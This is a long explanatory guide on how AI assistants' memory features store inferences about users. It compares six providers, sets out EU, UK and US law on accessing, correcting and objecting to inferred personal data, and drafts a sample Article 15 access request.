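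OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* says that when someone accepts an invitation to merge their personal account into a company's ChatGPT workspace, their memories merge too. If Nora accepted such an invitation from her employer, the entry "is planning to resign" would move with her. OpenAI's memory page does not say that her manager could read it, but workspace owners would control which memory settings she has, so she would do better to correct the entry before she accepts.

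### Moving memory to another assistant

Gemini and Claude can import a profile from a competitor. Google supplies a prompt that the user pastes into the old assistant. That assistant writes a summary of the user's preferences, which the user then pastes into Gemini. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* also describes uploading a ZIP file of past chats. Anthropic calls its import and export feature experimental.

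This is convenient and gives the user a readable text to check before passing it on, but it can also make a wrong inference look more reliable. Suppose Nora pastes in a summary that ends "is planning to resign". ChatGPT inferred this, but Gemini receives it in a message from Nora and could reasonably treat it as something she said. If she uploads her chats as well, Gemini also gets her original question about notice and can misread it again.

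Each import creates a copy that another company controls. Deleting the entry from ChatGPT afterwards would not affect Google's copy. Google lets users delete imported chats one at a time or delete all the chats from one ZIP file at once.

### The six assistants side by side

A dash means the provider's main page on the feature doesn't cover the point. The Copilot column covers personal accounts, and some of its entries apply only to the older app.

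| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of description | October 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 | August 2026 | Mid-2025; ads October 2025 | April and May 2025 |
| Memory on by default | – | Yes on personal plans; no on Team and Enterprise | Yes in Europe | – | – | – |
| Display complete | No, it is a summary | Yes, according to Anthropic, but chat search is separate | No promise that it is | Lists saved memories only | Lists remembered details only | – |
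| Single items | Correct or delete | Edit or delete | Edit or delete | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Effect of deleting a chat | Saved memories may remain | Entries remain; the older Enterprise version updates | Gemini stops using it to personalise | Older app stops using it to personalise | – | – |
| Sensitive topics | Can appear | Off unless the user opts in | Can appear | Microsoft advises against sharing them | Meta excludes them from ad targeting | – |
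| Memory in the export | – | Yes | Check the file | – | Check the file | Check the file |
| Training | Yes, with a switch | – | Yes, with a switch | Yes, with a switch (older app) | Yes | Yes, with a switch |
| Advertising | Free and Go plans, with a switch | – | No | Yes, with a switch | Yes, depending on region | xAI does not share data for ads |
| Safety checks | Yes, even with memory off | Yes | Yes, even with "Keep activity" off | Yes (older app) | – | Yes |
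| Region and account differences | No personalised ads at first in the EEA and Switzerland; work plans have separate rules | Organisations control availability | Deeper app links began in the US | Work accounts have separate rules | Personalised recommendations began in the US and Canada | No memory in the EU or UK at launch |

### Seeing, judging, changing and confirming

Claude gives users the best view of the profile, because Anthropic promises a full list and includes it in the export. ChatGPT and Gemini show only part of the profile in their summaries. Copilot and Meta AI list saved details but not the other data that shapes their answers. Grok users can delete individual memories, but xAI's FAQ does not explain how to see everything Grok has remembered.

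ChatGPT gives users the most help in judging what they find in their profile, because its "Sources" list can link an answer to the chat behind it. The list explains individual answers, though, not each line of the profile summary. Claude links to old chats when it refers to them, but Anthropic describes no link from a topic in the profile to the conversation that produced it. In March 2026 Google offered Gemini users a "Try without personalization" option, which shows how much the profile affected an answer but not where a claim came from. Microsoft, Meta and xAI describe nothing comparable for the memories of Copilot, Meta AI and Grok.

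Claude and Gemini let users edit the stored profile directly. ChatGPT accepts corrections, but its background synthesis may later reword the corrected text. Copilot, Meta AI and Grok let users delete entries, which is enough when an entry is false but not when it needs rewording.

All six assistants are weakest at confirming that a change worked. A detail missing from ChatGPT's summary may not have been deleted, because the summary can leave details out, and OpenAI gives no fixed time for changes to take effect. Gemini's summary has a similar problem. In Claude, a missing topic is better evidence of deletion because the list is supposed to be complete, but chat search can still bring back the original conversation. Microsoft told users of the older Copilot app to check a change by asking again "What do you know about me?", which tests only what Copilot includes in its reply. None of the six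 providers says it gives users a dated record of what it deleted and from which stores.

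## When an inference is personal data and what justifies keeping it

Providers choose which controls to offer in an assistant's settings, but users' rights under the GDPR don't depend on that choice. Those rights apply only to personal data, which the law defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Nora is identifiable because the entries sit in her account, and the entry about her difficult manager clearly relates to her. A provider could argue that "fears failure" is not personal data, because Nora never supplied it and it reflects the system's own assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has ruled on similar arguments in two cases that seem to conflict.

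### From an immigration file to an exam script

In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see "the minute", an internal document in which a case officer explains a decision. A minute contains facts such as the applicant's name, nationality and religion, followed by a legal analysis that may discuss whether the officer believes the applicant. Until July 2009 the immigration service handed minutes over on request. It stopped because of the workload, because applicants often misunderstood the analyses, and because officers had begun to write down less of their thinking.

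The CJEU held that the facts were personal data, even where they appeared inside the analysis, but that the analysis itself was not. It saw the analysis as information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant. It also reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have errors corrected, which an applicant can't do with a legal analysis. Access to the analysis would instead have served open government, which data-protection law doesn't cover.

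In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that "any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments, provided that their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. Nowak, a trainee accountant, had asked the Irish accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him. It sent him some documents but withheld the script of an exam he had failed. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed with the institute that the script was not personal data, but the CJEU held that it was.

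The examiner's comments were linked to Nowak by their content, purpose and effect. They assessed his knowledge, the examiner wrote them to record that assessment, and they could affect his chance of entering the profession. They were also the examiner's personal data, because one statement can relate to several people.

The Commissioner and the Irish government had argued against this result partly because it would give candidates rights of access and rectification. The CJEU answered that the consequences of calling something personal data can't decide whether it is personal data. That is hard to reconcile with *YS*, where the Court had relied partly on the applicant's inability to correct the analysis. The Court did not overrule *YS* but contrasted it with this case, because an exam script can be checked for errors. The institute might have mixed up two candidates' papers, or the comments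 might not record what the examiner really thought.

### Applying the cases to "fears failure"

The inference "fears failure" is linked to Nora in the same three ways. It describes her character, the provider keeps it to adapt answers to her, and it could lead to advice that steers her away from a promotion. Under *Nowak*, any one of these links would be enough for the inference to relate to her.

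A provider that relied on *YS* would have to show that the entry resembles a legal analysis, and it doesn't. The Dutch officers were applying general rules to facts, whereas "Fears failure" applies no rule and is much closer to an examiner's remark that a candidate hasn't understood the subject. Nora can also check the entry to some extent, for example by pointing out that it rests on one email.

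A later judgment makes it even harder for the provider to argue that an inference is not personal data. In *FF v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde*, a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency, the CJEU explained that personal data includes information that results from processing other personal data, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. An assistant's inference fits that description. "Is planning to resign" is personal data even though it is false, because a right to correct inaccurate data would make no sense if only true statements were personal data.

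*YS* still matters for material around the entry. The instructions that tell a model what to save are comparable to the exam questions in Nowak's case, which the CJEU excluded from the right of access because they were not the candidate's personal data. Nora therefore can't use that right to obtain a provider's standard prompt. A model's working notes are harder to classify. Suppose a log reads "User seems anxious about work; durable traits should be saved". The rule about durable traits concerns the system, but Nora has a good claim to the remark about anxiety, since the CJEU treated facts inside an analysis as personal data in *YS*.

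Some entries, such as "Has a difficult relationship with her manager", are also about someone else. The manager may be identifiable from the email Nora pasted in. The GDPR doesn't apply to Nora's use of the assistant if it is purely personal, but it does apply to the company that runs the assistant. The company may therefore have to consider the manager's rights when it answers a request from Nora. Google relies on its legitimate interests, a legal basis discussed below, when it handles information about other people that users give Gemini, such as an email from a named contact.

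Deriving "fears failure" is also profiling, which Article 4(4) defines as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Concluding from an email that Nora fears failure is an evaluation, whereas saving "is vegetarian" because a user said so is not. "Is planning to resign" also counts because it analyses or predicts her behaviour. Controllers may profile people if they have a legal basis, but the label gives Nora some protection because the rules on objections and automated decisions expressly mention profiling.

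### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Suppose that in June Nora asks the assistant how to read a blood glucose meter, and then asks for a week of low-sugar dinners. The assistant saves the entry "Has diabetes", but the meter belongs to her father, who is staying with her.

Health is one of the special categories of data in Article 9, along with ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation and a few others. A controller may not process such data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is the most realistic exception for a consumer assistant.

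In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), the CJEU considered in 2022 a Lithuanian law that required the heads of bodies receiving public money to declare their private interests. The declarations were published online and could name a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader could often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it, so the CJEU held that publishing it was processing of sensitive data.

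The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, summarises the test for special category data as whether the data are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". If they are, the controller needs an Article 9 exception as well as an ordinary legal basis under Article 6. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* predicted a significant effect on organisations that process personal data.

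Two further CJEU judgments together make "has diabetes" health data about Nora, although she doesn't have diabetes and asked because of her father. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct. In a 2024 case, *Lindenapotheke*, it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data about the customer, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

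Taken literally, this case law would mean that almost any long chat history contains sensitive data, since even a request for recipes during Ramadan may reveal a religion. Requiring explicit consent for every such hint would make it difficult to run an assistant at all. The argument for requiring consent is much stronger for a memory entry, because the system has already drawn the sensitive conclusion and saved it for reuse. A provider could prevent that by filtering entries before saving them.

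"Fears failure" is a borderline case. On its own it looks like an ordinary personality trait. "Has an anxiety disorder" would be health data, and a summary that mentions the fear of failure alongside visits to a therapist might be too. A provider that receives a complaint should therefore check the surrounding text as well as the line itself.

Google's warning about sensitive information in Memory covers only what "you provided in your chats", so it would not cover Gemini's inference that Nora has diabetes. Consent has to be specific and informed, so a general agreement to use Memory is a doubtful basis for keeping a health inference. Claude's separate opt-in for sensitive topics comes closer to what Article 9 requires.

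### Consent, contract and legitimate interests

Even ordinary personal data need one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Three of them could realistically cover an assistant's memory. The provider's choice among the three affects what a user can demand, though the rights of access and rectification apply under all of them.

| Legal basis | What the provider must show | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
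| Consent | The user agreed freely, by a clear action, to this particular use | Withdraw consent at any time, after which the provider must delete the data unless it has another legal basis |
| Contract | It could not deliver what the user signed up for without the data | Dispute that the data are necessary, or end the contract; the right to object does not apply |
| Legitimate interests | It has a genuine interest, needs the data for it, and the user's interests do not outweigh it | Object under Article 21, after which the provider must stop unless it has compelling grounds |

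When a provider relies on consent or a contract to process data, users also have a right to receive data in a form they can take to another service. This right covers only data the user provided, which does not include inferences under the EU regulators' guidance. Nora could take her chats with her, but she would have to use the right of access to get the inference "fears failure".

Google relies on consent for Memory, but this is open to challenge because the setting is on by default in Europe. The GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, and recital 32, part of its explanatory introduction, excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. Google would therefore need to have obtained users' agreement at some other point, perhaps during sign-up. Article 7 requires the controller to be able to prove that a person consented, so Nora could ask Google when she agreed and what wording she saw.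 Because she lives in Dublin, her request should go to Google Ireland Limited, which provides Gemini in the European Economic Area. Google LLC, in the United States, provides it in the UK.

The same privacy notice lists legitimate interests as the legal basis for customising Google's services, and gives using past conversations to produce a more relevant answer as an example. That use is hard to distinguish from Memory. If Nora withdrew her consent, Google might turn off Memory but continue to draw on her old chats on the basis of legitimate interests. The EDPB's guidelines on consent do not allow a controller to switch to a different basis when consent fails, but Google could reply that these were always two separate uses. Nora can avoid the dispute by withdrawing consent and objecting to the use based on legitimate interests in the same message. Google takes objections through a form in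 its Help Centre or the "Report legal issue" option under a Gemini response.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) applies to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Earlier versions gave contract as the legal basis for answering prompts, and legitimate interests as the basis for improving and training OpenAI's models. Memory could arguably fall under either. Article 13 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell people which basis it relies on for each purpose, so an adviser who can't tell which basis covers memory should ask OpenAI before drafting the request.

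Contract is probably the weakest of the three legal bases for inferences. In the 2023 Meta case, the CJEU held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract, and it doubted that personalised content on a social network met this test. Memory may not meet it either, since ChatGPT still answers questions with memory off. A provider has a better case when saving the information is what the user requested, for example by asking it to remember that they are vegetarian, but few memory entries begin with such a request.

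To rely on legitimate interests, a provider must balance its reasons for keeping an entry against the user's interests. Giving better answers is a legitimate aim, and the EDPB accepted in a 2024 opinion that offering a conversational agent to assist users can be one. The provider must also show that it needs the entry. It may not need "fears failure", because "wants careful feedback on important emails" might help Nora just as much without describing her character. Finally, it must consider what users reasonably expect. Someone who pastes in an email for editing may expect the assistant to remember her preferred tone, but a note about her psychology would probably surprise her. I think a provider would struggle to justify "fears failure" on this basis and could usually justify "prefers short replies".

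### Objecting to the profile

A person who objects under Article 21 must give grounds relating to their own situation. Nora could write that the entry concerns a dispute at work and might reach her employer if her account became part of a company workspace. She doesn't have to prove that the entry is wrong, so she can object even to a statement that nobody can prove or disprove. The provider must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. While it decides, she can ask it under Article 18 to restrict its use of the entry.

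The main advantage of objecting is that the provider bears the burden of proof. To keep "fears failure", it has to give a compelling reason, and slightly better answers are unlikely to be one. If the objection succeeds, Nora can also require the provider to erase the inference.

Objections to direct marketing are simpler, because the controller must stop the marketing and any related profiling without weighing its interests against the person's. If an assistant used memory to choose advertisements for Nora, she could probably stop that use with a one-sentence objection. The right would not make the provider remove the entry from the memory it uses for ordinary answers, so she should mention both uses.

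### When an automated decision is involved

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases the controller must at least let the person obtain human involvement, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data face tighter limits.

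Most assistant memory falls outside this rule. If the assistant tells Nora that a training course is hardly worth starting, she still decides whether to take it. The rule is more likely to apply when a system acts on the profile by itself. An assistant handling her job applications might skip a promotion because its memory listed her as leaving, and she might not find out until after the deadline. Losing that chance could well be significant enough, though she would have to answer the argument that she had asked the assistant to choose for her.

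The rules on solely automated decisions may also apply when another organisation uses an assistant's inference. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender draws strongly. If an employer's screening software relied heavily on an assistant's statement that Nora was about to resign, she could argue that producing the statement was itself an automated decision. The case would be different if a manager read the statement and then made up his own mind, because the decision would not be solely automated.

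### A right to reasonable inferences

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argues that these rules protect people poorly against conclusions others draw about them. It calls inferences "economy class" personal data because, even when an inference falls within the definition, the person often can't show that it is false or take it to another service. The paper also reads *YS* and *Nowak* as a sign that the CJEU doesn't see data-protection law as a way to review whether an assessment was sound.

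"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using one, the controller would have to explain why the source data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

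"Fears failure" would be hard to justify under those questions, because the only evidence is one email and the trait is barely relevant to editing it. But an entry that affects only the tone of chat answers might not qualify as high-risk, so Nora could have no remedy under the proposed right unless someone also used the profile for something important, such as hiring.

The opposing view is that the GDPR already requires much of this. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. A controller relying on legitimate interests must justify the processing before it starts and defend it afterwards if the person objects. Recital 71 calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to reduce errors in profiling. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in a 2020 article, *Opinions can be incorrect (in our opinion)!*, that the accuracy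 principle applies to opinions as well as facts.

The disagreement depends largely on whether regulators and courts will examine the reasoning behind an inference. Recitals help courts interpret the law but don't bind controllers alone, and a controller doesn't have to send users its balancing test unprompted. If regulators check only whether a provider recorded its own system's output correctly, Wachter and Mittelstadt are right about the gap. But the existing rights look more useful for assistants than they did for the advertising and credit scores that dominated the debate in 2019. A memory entry is usually a plain-language sentence attached to one account, so a user can object to it without understanding the model that wrote it.

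### California, Minnesota and the UK

California's privacy law defines personal information to include inferences a business draws to create a profile reflecting, among other things, a consumer's preferences, "psychological trends", behaviour or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General concluded that the right to know what a business holds extends to inferences the business made itself, even from public information. A business may protect its algorithm as a trade secret but must normally disclose the inference. Such opinions are advisory, but the statute's wording is clear enough that an inference such as "fears failure" would easily count as personal information. It is less certain that consumers can have inferences deleted, because the law describes the right to deletion as covering information the business collected from the consumer.

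Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, goes further when a company profiles someone to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. That person can question the result, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, learn what they could have done to get a different decision. They can also review the data used and, if it was inaccurate, have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. Unlike Article 22, the Act doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It is the closest existing law to the challenge that Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted, but it doesn't cover an entry that only affects an assistant's answers. It also excludes people acting in an employment context, so it may not help with a decision about someone's job.

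The UK defines personal data as the EU does, and the rulings in Nowak's case and the Dutch one became part of UK law before Brexit took full effect. The 2022 ruling on inferred sensitive data came later, so British courts may take it into account but need not follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations automate more decisions if they provide safeguards such as human review. It keeps stricter conditions for decisions that rely on special category data. An entry such as "has diabetes" could therefore bring an automated decision under the stricter rules, while "fears failure" probably would not.

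### Changes that may come

In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a position on GDPR amendments that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus. Under the Commission's proposal, as White describes it, data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily have been personal data. Nora's entries would probably still have been personal data for the provider, which knows whose account they are in. Copies under a random identifier, such as logs or embeddings that a provider passed to another company, would have been more likely to fall outside the definition.

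The member states removed that change early. The digital-rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), also welcomed the removal of changes to the structure of Article 22. In April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, the member states rejected a new article that would have authorised AI training on the basis of legitimate interests. However, the text they approved in October includes a version of it, Article 88bis.

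The privacy group noyb, which is campaigning against the article, argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* that it would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. noyb acknowledges that the text refers to the right to object but points out that this right would exist anyway. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) is more measured, reporting that Article 6 would remain the legal basis and that people would keep the right to object, though Rudl calls that basis shaky. If "in the context of AI" covers an assistant's memory, a provider would have less reason to ask for consent, and users would have to object afterwards.

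None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the data-protection parts, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Rudl reports that Parliament was expected to settle its position in February, but the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks have paused after a split in the largest political group.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published an early report on AI agents in January 2026 that listed unintended inference of special category data among the risks. Spain's data-protection authority followed in February with guidance that controllers must limit and manage an agent's memory. Both documents support the case for filtering an entry like "has diabetes" before saving it. The choice between consent and legitimate interests as the legal basis for a consumer assistant's memory is still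 open to challenge, and a complaint about a single well-documented entry would be a good way to test it.

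## Getting a full copy of the profile

Nora can collect her profile in four steps: read the settings page, ask the assistant, download the export, and send the provider a formal access request. The first three usually take minutes or hours, while the provider normally has a month to answer the fourth. The first three are worth doing first because they give her specific entries to ask about in the request.

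She should finish all four before she corrects or deletes anything. The right of access covers the data a provider still holds, so an entry she has already deleted may be missing from the copy. She could also lose evidence by turning off "Reference chat history" in ChatGPT. In the meantime, she can use temporary chats that don't draw on her profile.

### The settings page and the assistant's own answer

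Claude's settings page may show the full profile, but ChatGPT's may not. ChatGPT's summary may also change before OpenAI answers a request for a copy, so Nora should take dated screenshots.

Asking the assistant sometimes reveals more of the profile. Axios' *Make AI remember you* (2026) suggests telling it to list its saved memories and propose what to edit, delete or add. Schneier's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) reproduces Willison's prompt for printing ChatGPT's hidden profile. The prompt worked only on paid plans with "Reference chat history" turned on, and it may not work on the rebuilt system.

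A blunter prompt asks the assistant what it has worked out that the user never said. According to Forward Future's *Your chatbot has a file on you*, a test of ChatGPT and Gemini with such questions produced an estimate of earnings based on a nanny's contract and a German-made car. It also produced a long-term foot complaint, deduced from a year's worth of questions about a sore toe, and a psychological profile that mentioned trust issues. These answers don't prove that the companies had stored those conclusions, because a model that can see old chats can draw new inferences on the spot. Nora might read "fears failure" in the answer even if no such entry existed before she asked.

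Even asking the assistant to list its stored entries gives weak evidence, because the model can skip or invent items. It also has no access to data that the application leaves out of its input, such as a label in an advertising system. When Rehberger asked ChatGPT about the topic tags it seemed to attach to his chats, the reply mentioned internal wiki pages. He warned on Embrace The Red that ChatGPT might have made this up.

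In ChatGPT, Nora can open a temporary chat and choose to let it use her existing memories, so that her questions don't create new ones. She should avoid asking "Do you think I'm planning to resign?", which invites the model to agree. She can get more useful answers by asking for one category at a time, repeating the question in several new chats, and keeping the lines that recur and contain details a model couldn't guess.

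### The export

*I Asked an AI Chatbot for My Data*, an undated post on the personal blog thelocalstack.eu, compares what three services sent one user in Italy. ChatGPT's 482 MB export arrived within hours and held 971 conversations, 448 voice recordings, 71 images and a file with his birth year. Claude's 11 MB export included memories.json, which held 24 KB of prose about him. One line described his probation period as "his only escape window". Perplexity, an AI search service, made him email its privacy team and fill in a form, then sent 438 search threads and a spreadsheet of user data.

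The blogger, who wrote the post with an AI's help, concluded that OpenAI hoards raw data and Anthropic analyses its users. The files don't support that contrast, because ChatGPT also derives a profile from past chats. The companies may differ only in what they put in their exports. His list of the ChatGPT files includes no memories, yet the donated ChatGPT records that researchers studied did contain memory entries, so a missing memory file doesn't prove that no profile exists. Nora can search the export for "resign", "failure" and her manager's name, and note what appears on the settings page but not in the file.

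Providers often build exports around the right to data portability, which Article 20 of the GDPR limits to data people "provided". EU regulators count a person's activity on a service as provided, but not the conclusions a company draws from it, so the right covers Nora's chats but not the conclusion "fears failure". The right doesn't apply if the provider relies on legitimate interests. An export that satisfies Article 20 can therefore leave out much of what Article 15 requires.

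### What Article 15 requires

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a provider must confirm whether it is processing a person's data and, if so, give that person access to the data and information about how it is used. The provider must also explain the person's rights to have the data corrected or erased, to restrict or object to its processing, and to complain, and must describe the safeguards for any transfer outside the EU. The first copy is free. If the person makes the request electronically, the provider should normally reply in a common electronic format.

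| What the provider must supply | What that means for "Is planning to resign" |
|---|---|
| A copy of the data | The entry word for word, not a description of it |
| Purposes | Personalising answers, and any use for advertising, safety or training |
| Categories of data | For example, inferences about work |
| Recipients | Any contractor or other company that received the entry |
| Retention | A period, or the rule that decides it |
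| Source, if the data did not come from Nora | Any available record of where the entry came from |
| Automated decisions | Whether a system used the entry to decide something important about her, and how |

The CJEU settled what counts as a copy in *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023). In 2018 a man asked CRIF, the Austrian credit agency, for his data and for copies of the emails and database extracts that contained them. CRIF sent him a summary list, which the Austrian regulator accepted. The CJEU held that he was entitled to a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all his data, and that a general description or a list of categories is not a copy. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies what constitutes a "copy" of personal data* concludes that a summary is insufficient. OpenAI could not answer Nora with ChatGPT's memory summary alone if its systems held more about her than the summary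 shows.

The court also said that the controller must supply extracts from documents, or even whole documents, if the person needs them to exercise their rights. It singled out data generated from other data, where the context is essential to understanding them. An inference is data of this kind. "Is planning to resign" makes sense only beside the question about notice, so Nora has a strong claim to see the two together.

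The CJEU has held that data a controller generates fall under Article 14, which covers data not obtained from the person. This supports using the table's row on sources to ask where each inference came from, even though Nora typed the original question herself. The provider only has to give "available" information, though, and if its software never recorded which chat led to an entry, it may have little to offer beyond the chats themselves.

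A copy of an embedding would satisfy only half of the court's phrase, because a file of a thousand numbers is faithful but nobody could read it. A sensible answer to Nora's request would confirm that the index holds embeddings of her chats and include the passages they point to.

### Explaining the logic

The right to an explanation is more limited. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The agency that made the assessment told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

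The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

This duty covers only decisions within Article 22, which might include an assistant's decision to skip Nora's application for a promotion. A useful explanation would then be that the system took her question about notice as a plan to leave, and would otherwise have submitted the application. The provider could check this by rerunning the process with "for a colleague" added to the question.

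Part of the judgment is also relevant to ordinary memory. The Austrian court doubted that the information the agency disclosed matched the profile it had actually used, because that information suggested the customer was creditworthy. The CJEU answered that the right of access covers the actual profile. Nora can therefore ask for the text the model receives, even if the settings page shows a tidier version.

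### Trade secrets and other people's data

Article 15 allows limits to protect the rights of others, including trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU rejected that rule in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in that case. The GDPR's recitals add that these concerns should not lead a controller to refuse all information.

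A provider may well have good reason to keep secret the instructions it uses to build profiles in the background. It has much less reason to withhold a profile entry such as "Fears failure", which reveals almost nothing about those instructions. Safety labels are a harder case, because someone who knows exactly which phrases trigger a label can avoid them. A fair compromise would be to show users the label but not the phrases that trigger it.

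Information about other people is common enough in these profiles that Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives it a separate label when sorting ChatGPT memories. Returning the manager's email to Nora does him little harm, because she supplied it. Disclosing an inference about his health could harm him more, especially if it drew on a shared document that she had never opened. Under the *F.F.* judgment, controllers should look for a way of supplying the data that respects everyone's rights, and removing a name or a sentence will often be enough.

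### What to name in the request

A request for "all my data" is valid, but a provider can easily send the standard export and close the case. It is better to also list the specific data wanted.

| Ask for | Why it needs naming |
|---|---|
| Current entries, and deleted ones the provider still holds | OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days |
| Summaries that the settings page doesn't show | The visible summary may be a shortened version |
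| The profile text that the model receives | Rehberger found sections in 2025 that users could not see in their settings |
| Embeddings and the passages they point to | An export may contain the chats but not mention the index |
| Labels for safety, age or advertising | Separate systems may hold them, and the assistant may not have access to them |
| Edit history | It can show whether someone corrected an entry or the system reworded it; some ChatGPT plans keep earlier versions of saved memories |
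| Human review and training | A reviewer's notes on a chat are also about the user |

For the last item, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, recommends in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that a copy of training data include annotations and associated metadata. If a developer still has the training data but can't tell whether the model memorised them, the CNIL recommends that the developer confirm the data were used in training and say that memorisation is possible. The CNIL also accepts that a company may be unable to identify someone in its records, but the person can then supply details to help. If Google no longer links a reviewed chat to Nora's account, she could quote a distinctive sentence from the email.

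Her request might read:

> Under Article 15 GDPR, please send me all personal data you hold about me, including statements your systems inferred. Please include memory entries, every stored summary, the profile text your model receives, search-index data with the matching passages, any labels for safety, age or advertising, and the edit history. Give the date and source of each inference, and include the messages that led to the entry "Is planning to resign", which your settings page showed on 3 June. If you withhold anything, please tell me what it is and why.

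OpenAI takes privacy requests through its Privacy Portal. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that a representative can make a removal request for someone else but may have to prove their authority. An adviser should therefore attach a signed authorisation to an access request too.

A list also makes the request harder to dismiss as abusive. On 19 March 2026 the CJEU ruled in a case about the German optician Brillen Rottler that a controller may refuse a request made solely to obtain compensation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. Mondaq's *Weaponising access rights* points out that this can apply even to a first request, but that the controller must prove the abuse. A June draft of the pending GDPR amendments, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European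 Parliament* (2026), gives the example of someone who makes a request and offers to withdraw it in return for some benefit. Nora wants to check and correct her profile, which is what the right is for, and she can say so in the request.

### What came back

Few accounts of formal requests to assistant providers have been published, and most come from people in a dispute. The earliest, *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI* (Breunig, 2023), describes a Californian request from March 2023, in which Breunig asked OpenAI to disclose his data. Support staff promised to gather the information once they had verified his account, and said they had excluded his "organization's data" from training. Breunig had written as a private person and had not asked for that, so he had to write again to explain that he wanted disclosure.

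In May 2026 an anonymous campaign site, The Beast (2026), published a 25-question access request to OpenAI and a timeline that marks gaps as "no response". The site is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats ordinary requests. Besides personal data, its questions covered the retirement of models and research on their welfare, which fall outside Article 15. Including them was a mistake because it gives a provider an easy reason for delay. In the UK, Chaudhry (2026) alleges in *OpenAI used my therapy conversations to train AI* a wait of more than 160 days without a compliant answer.

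Nora can test a response more systematically by comparing it with the company's privacy policy, as *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) did for seven large services, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Google's notice lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the data it collects, so if a Gemini response contains neither, she has reason to ask why. She can also check the response against the provider's terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared six services and found that all except DeepSeek explicitly treat both the user's inputs and the model's outputs as personal data, so a copy without the assistant's replies would be hard to reconcile with those five services' terms.

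### Estimating what is missing

Nora can also roughly estimate how much she hasn't seen. Suppose the settings page shows 40 items, probing the assistant finds 30, and 20 appear in both lists. Probing found half of the items on the settings page. If it also found about half of the whole profile, the profile would hold about 60 items, and Nora would have seen 50 of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

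Here, 20 of the 30 probed items are also on the settings page, so the page seems to show two-thirds of the profile. If 40 items are two-thirds, the whole is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Nora has seen 50 different items (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves about 10 that neither route found. With numbers this small, the total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 from chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the two routes are independent and that either could find any item. Both assumptions fail if the settings page and the model draw on the same summary. Suppose the provider holds 120 items, but only 60 are in that summary. The page shows 40 of the 60, and probing finds 30 of the 60. The expected overlap is 40 × 30 / 60 = 20, so Nora gets the same counts and the same estimate of 60. She misses the other 60 items, which are in the search index or in safety and advertising systems. The estimate covers only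 the part of the profile that both routes can reach. It is even lower if both routes tend to find the same prominent items, because a larger overlap gives a smaller total.

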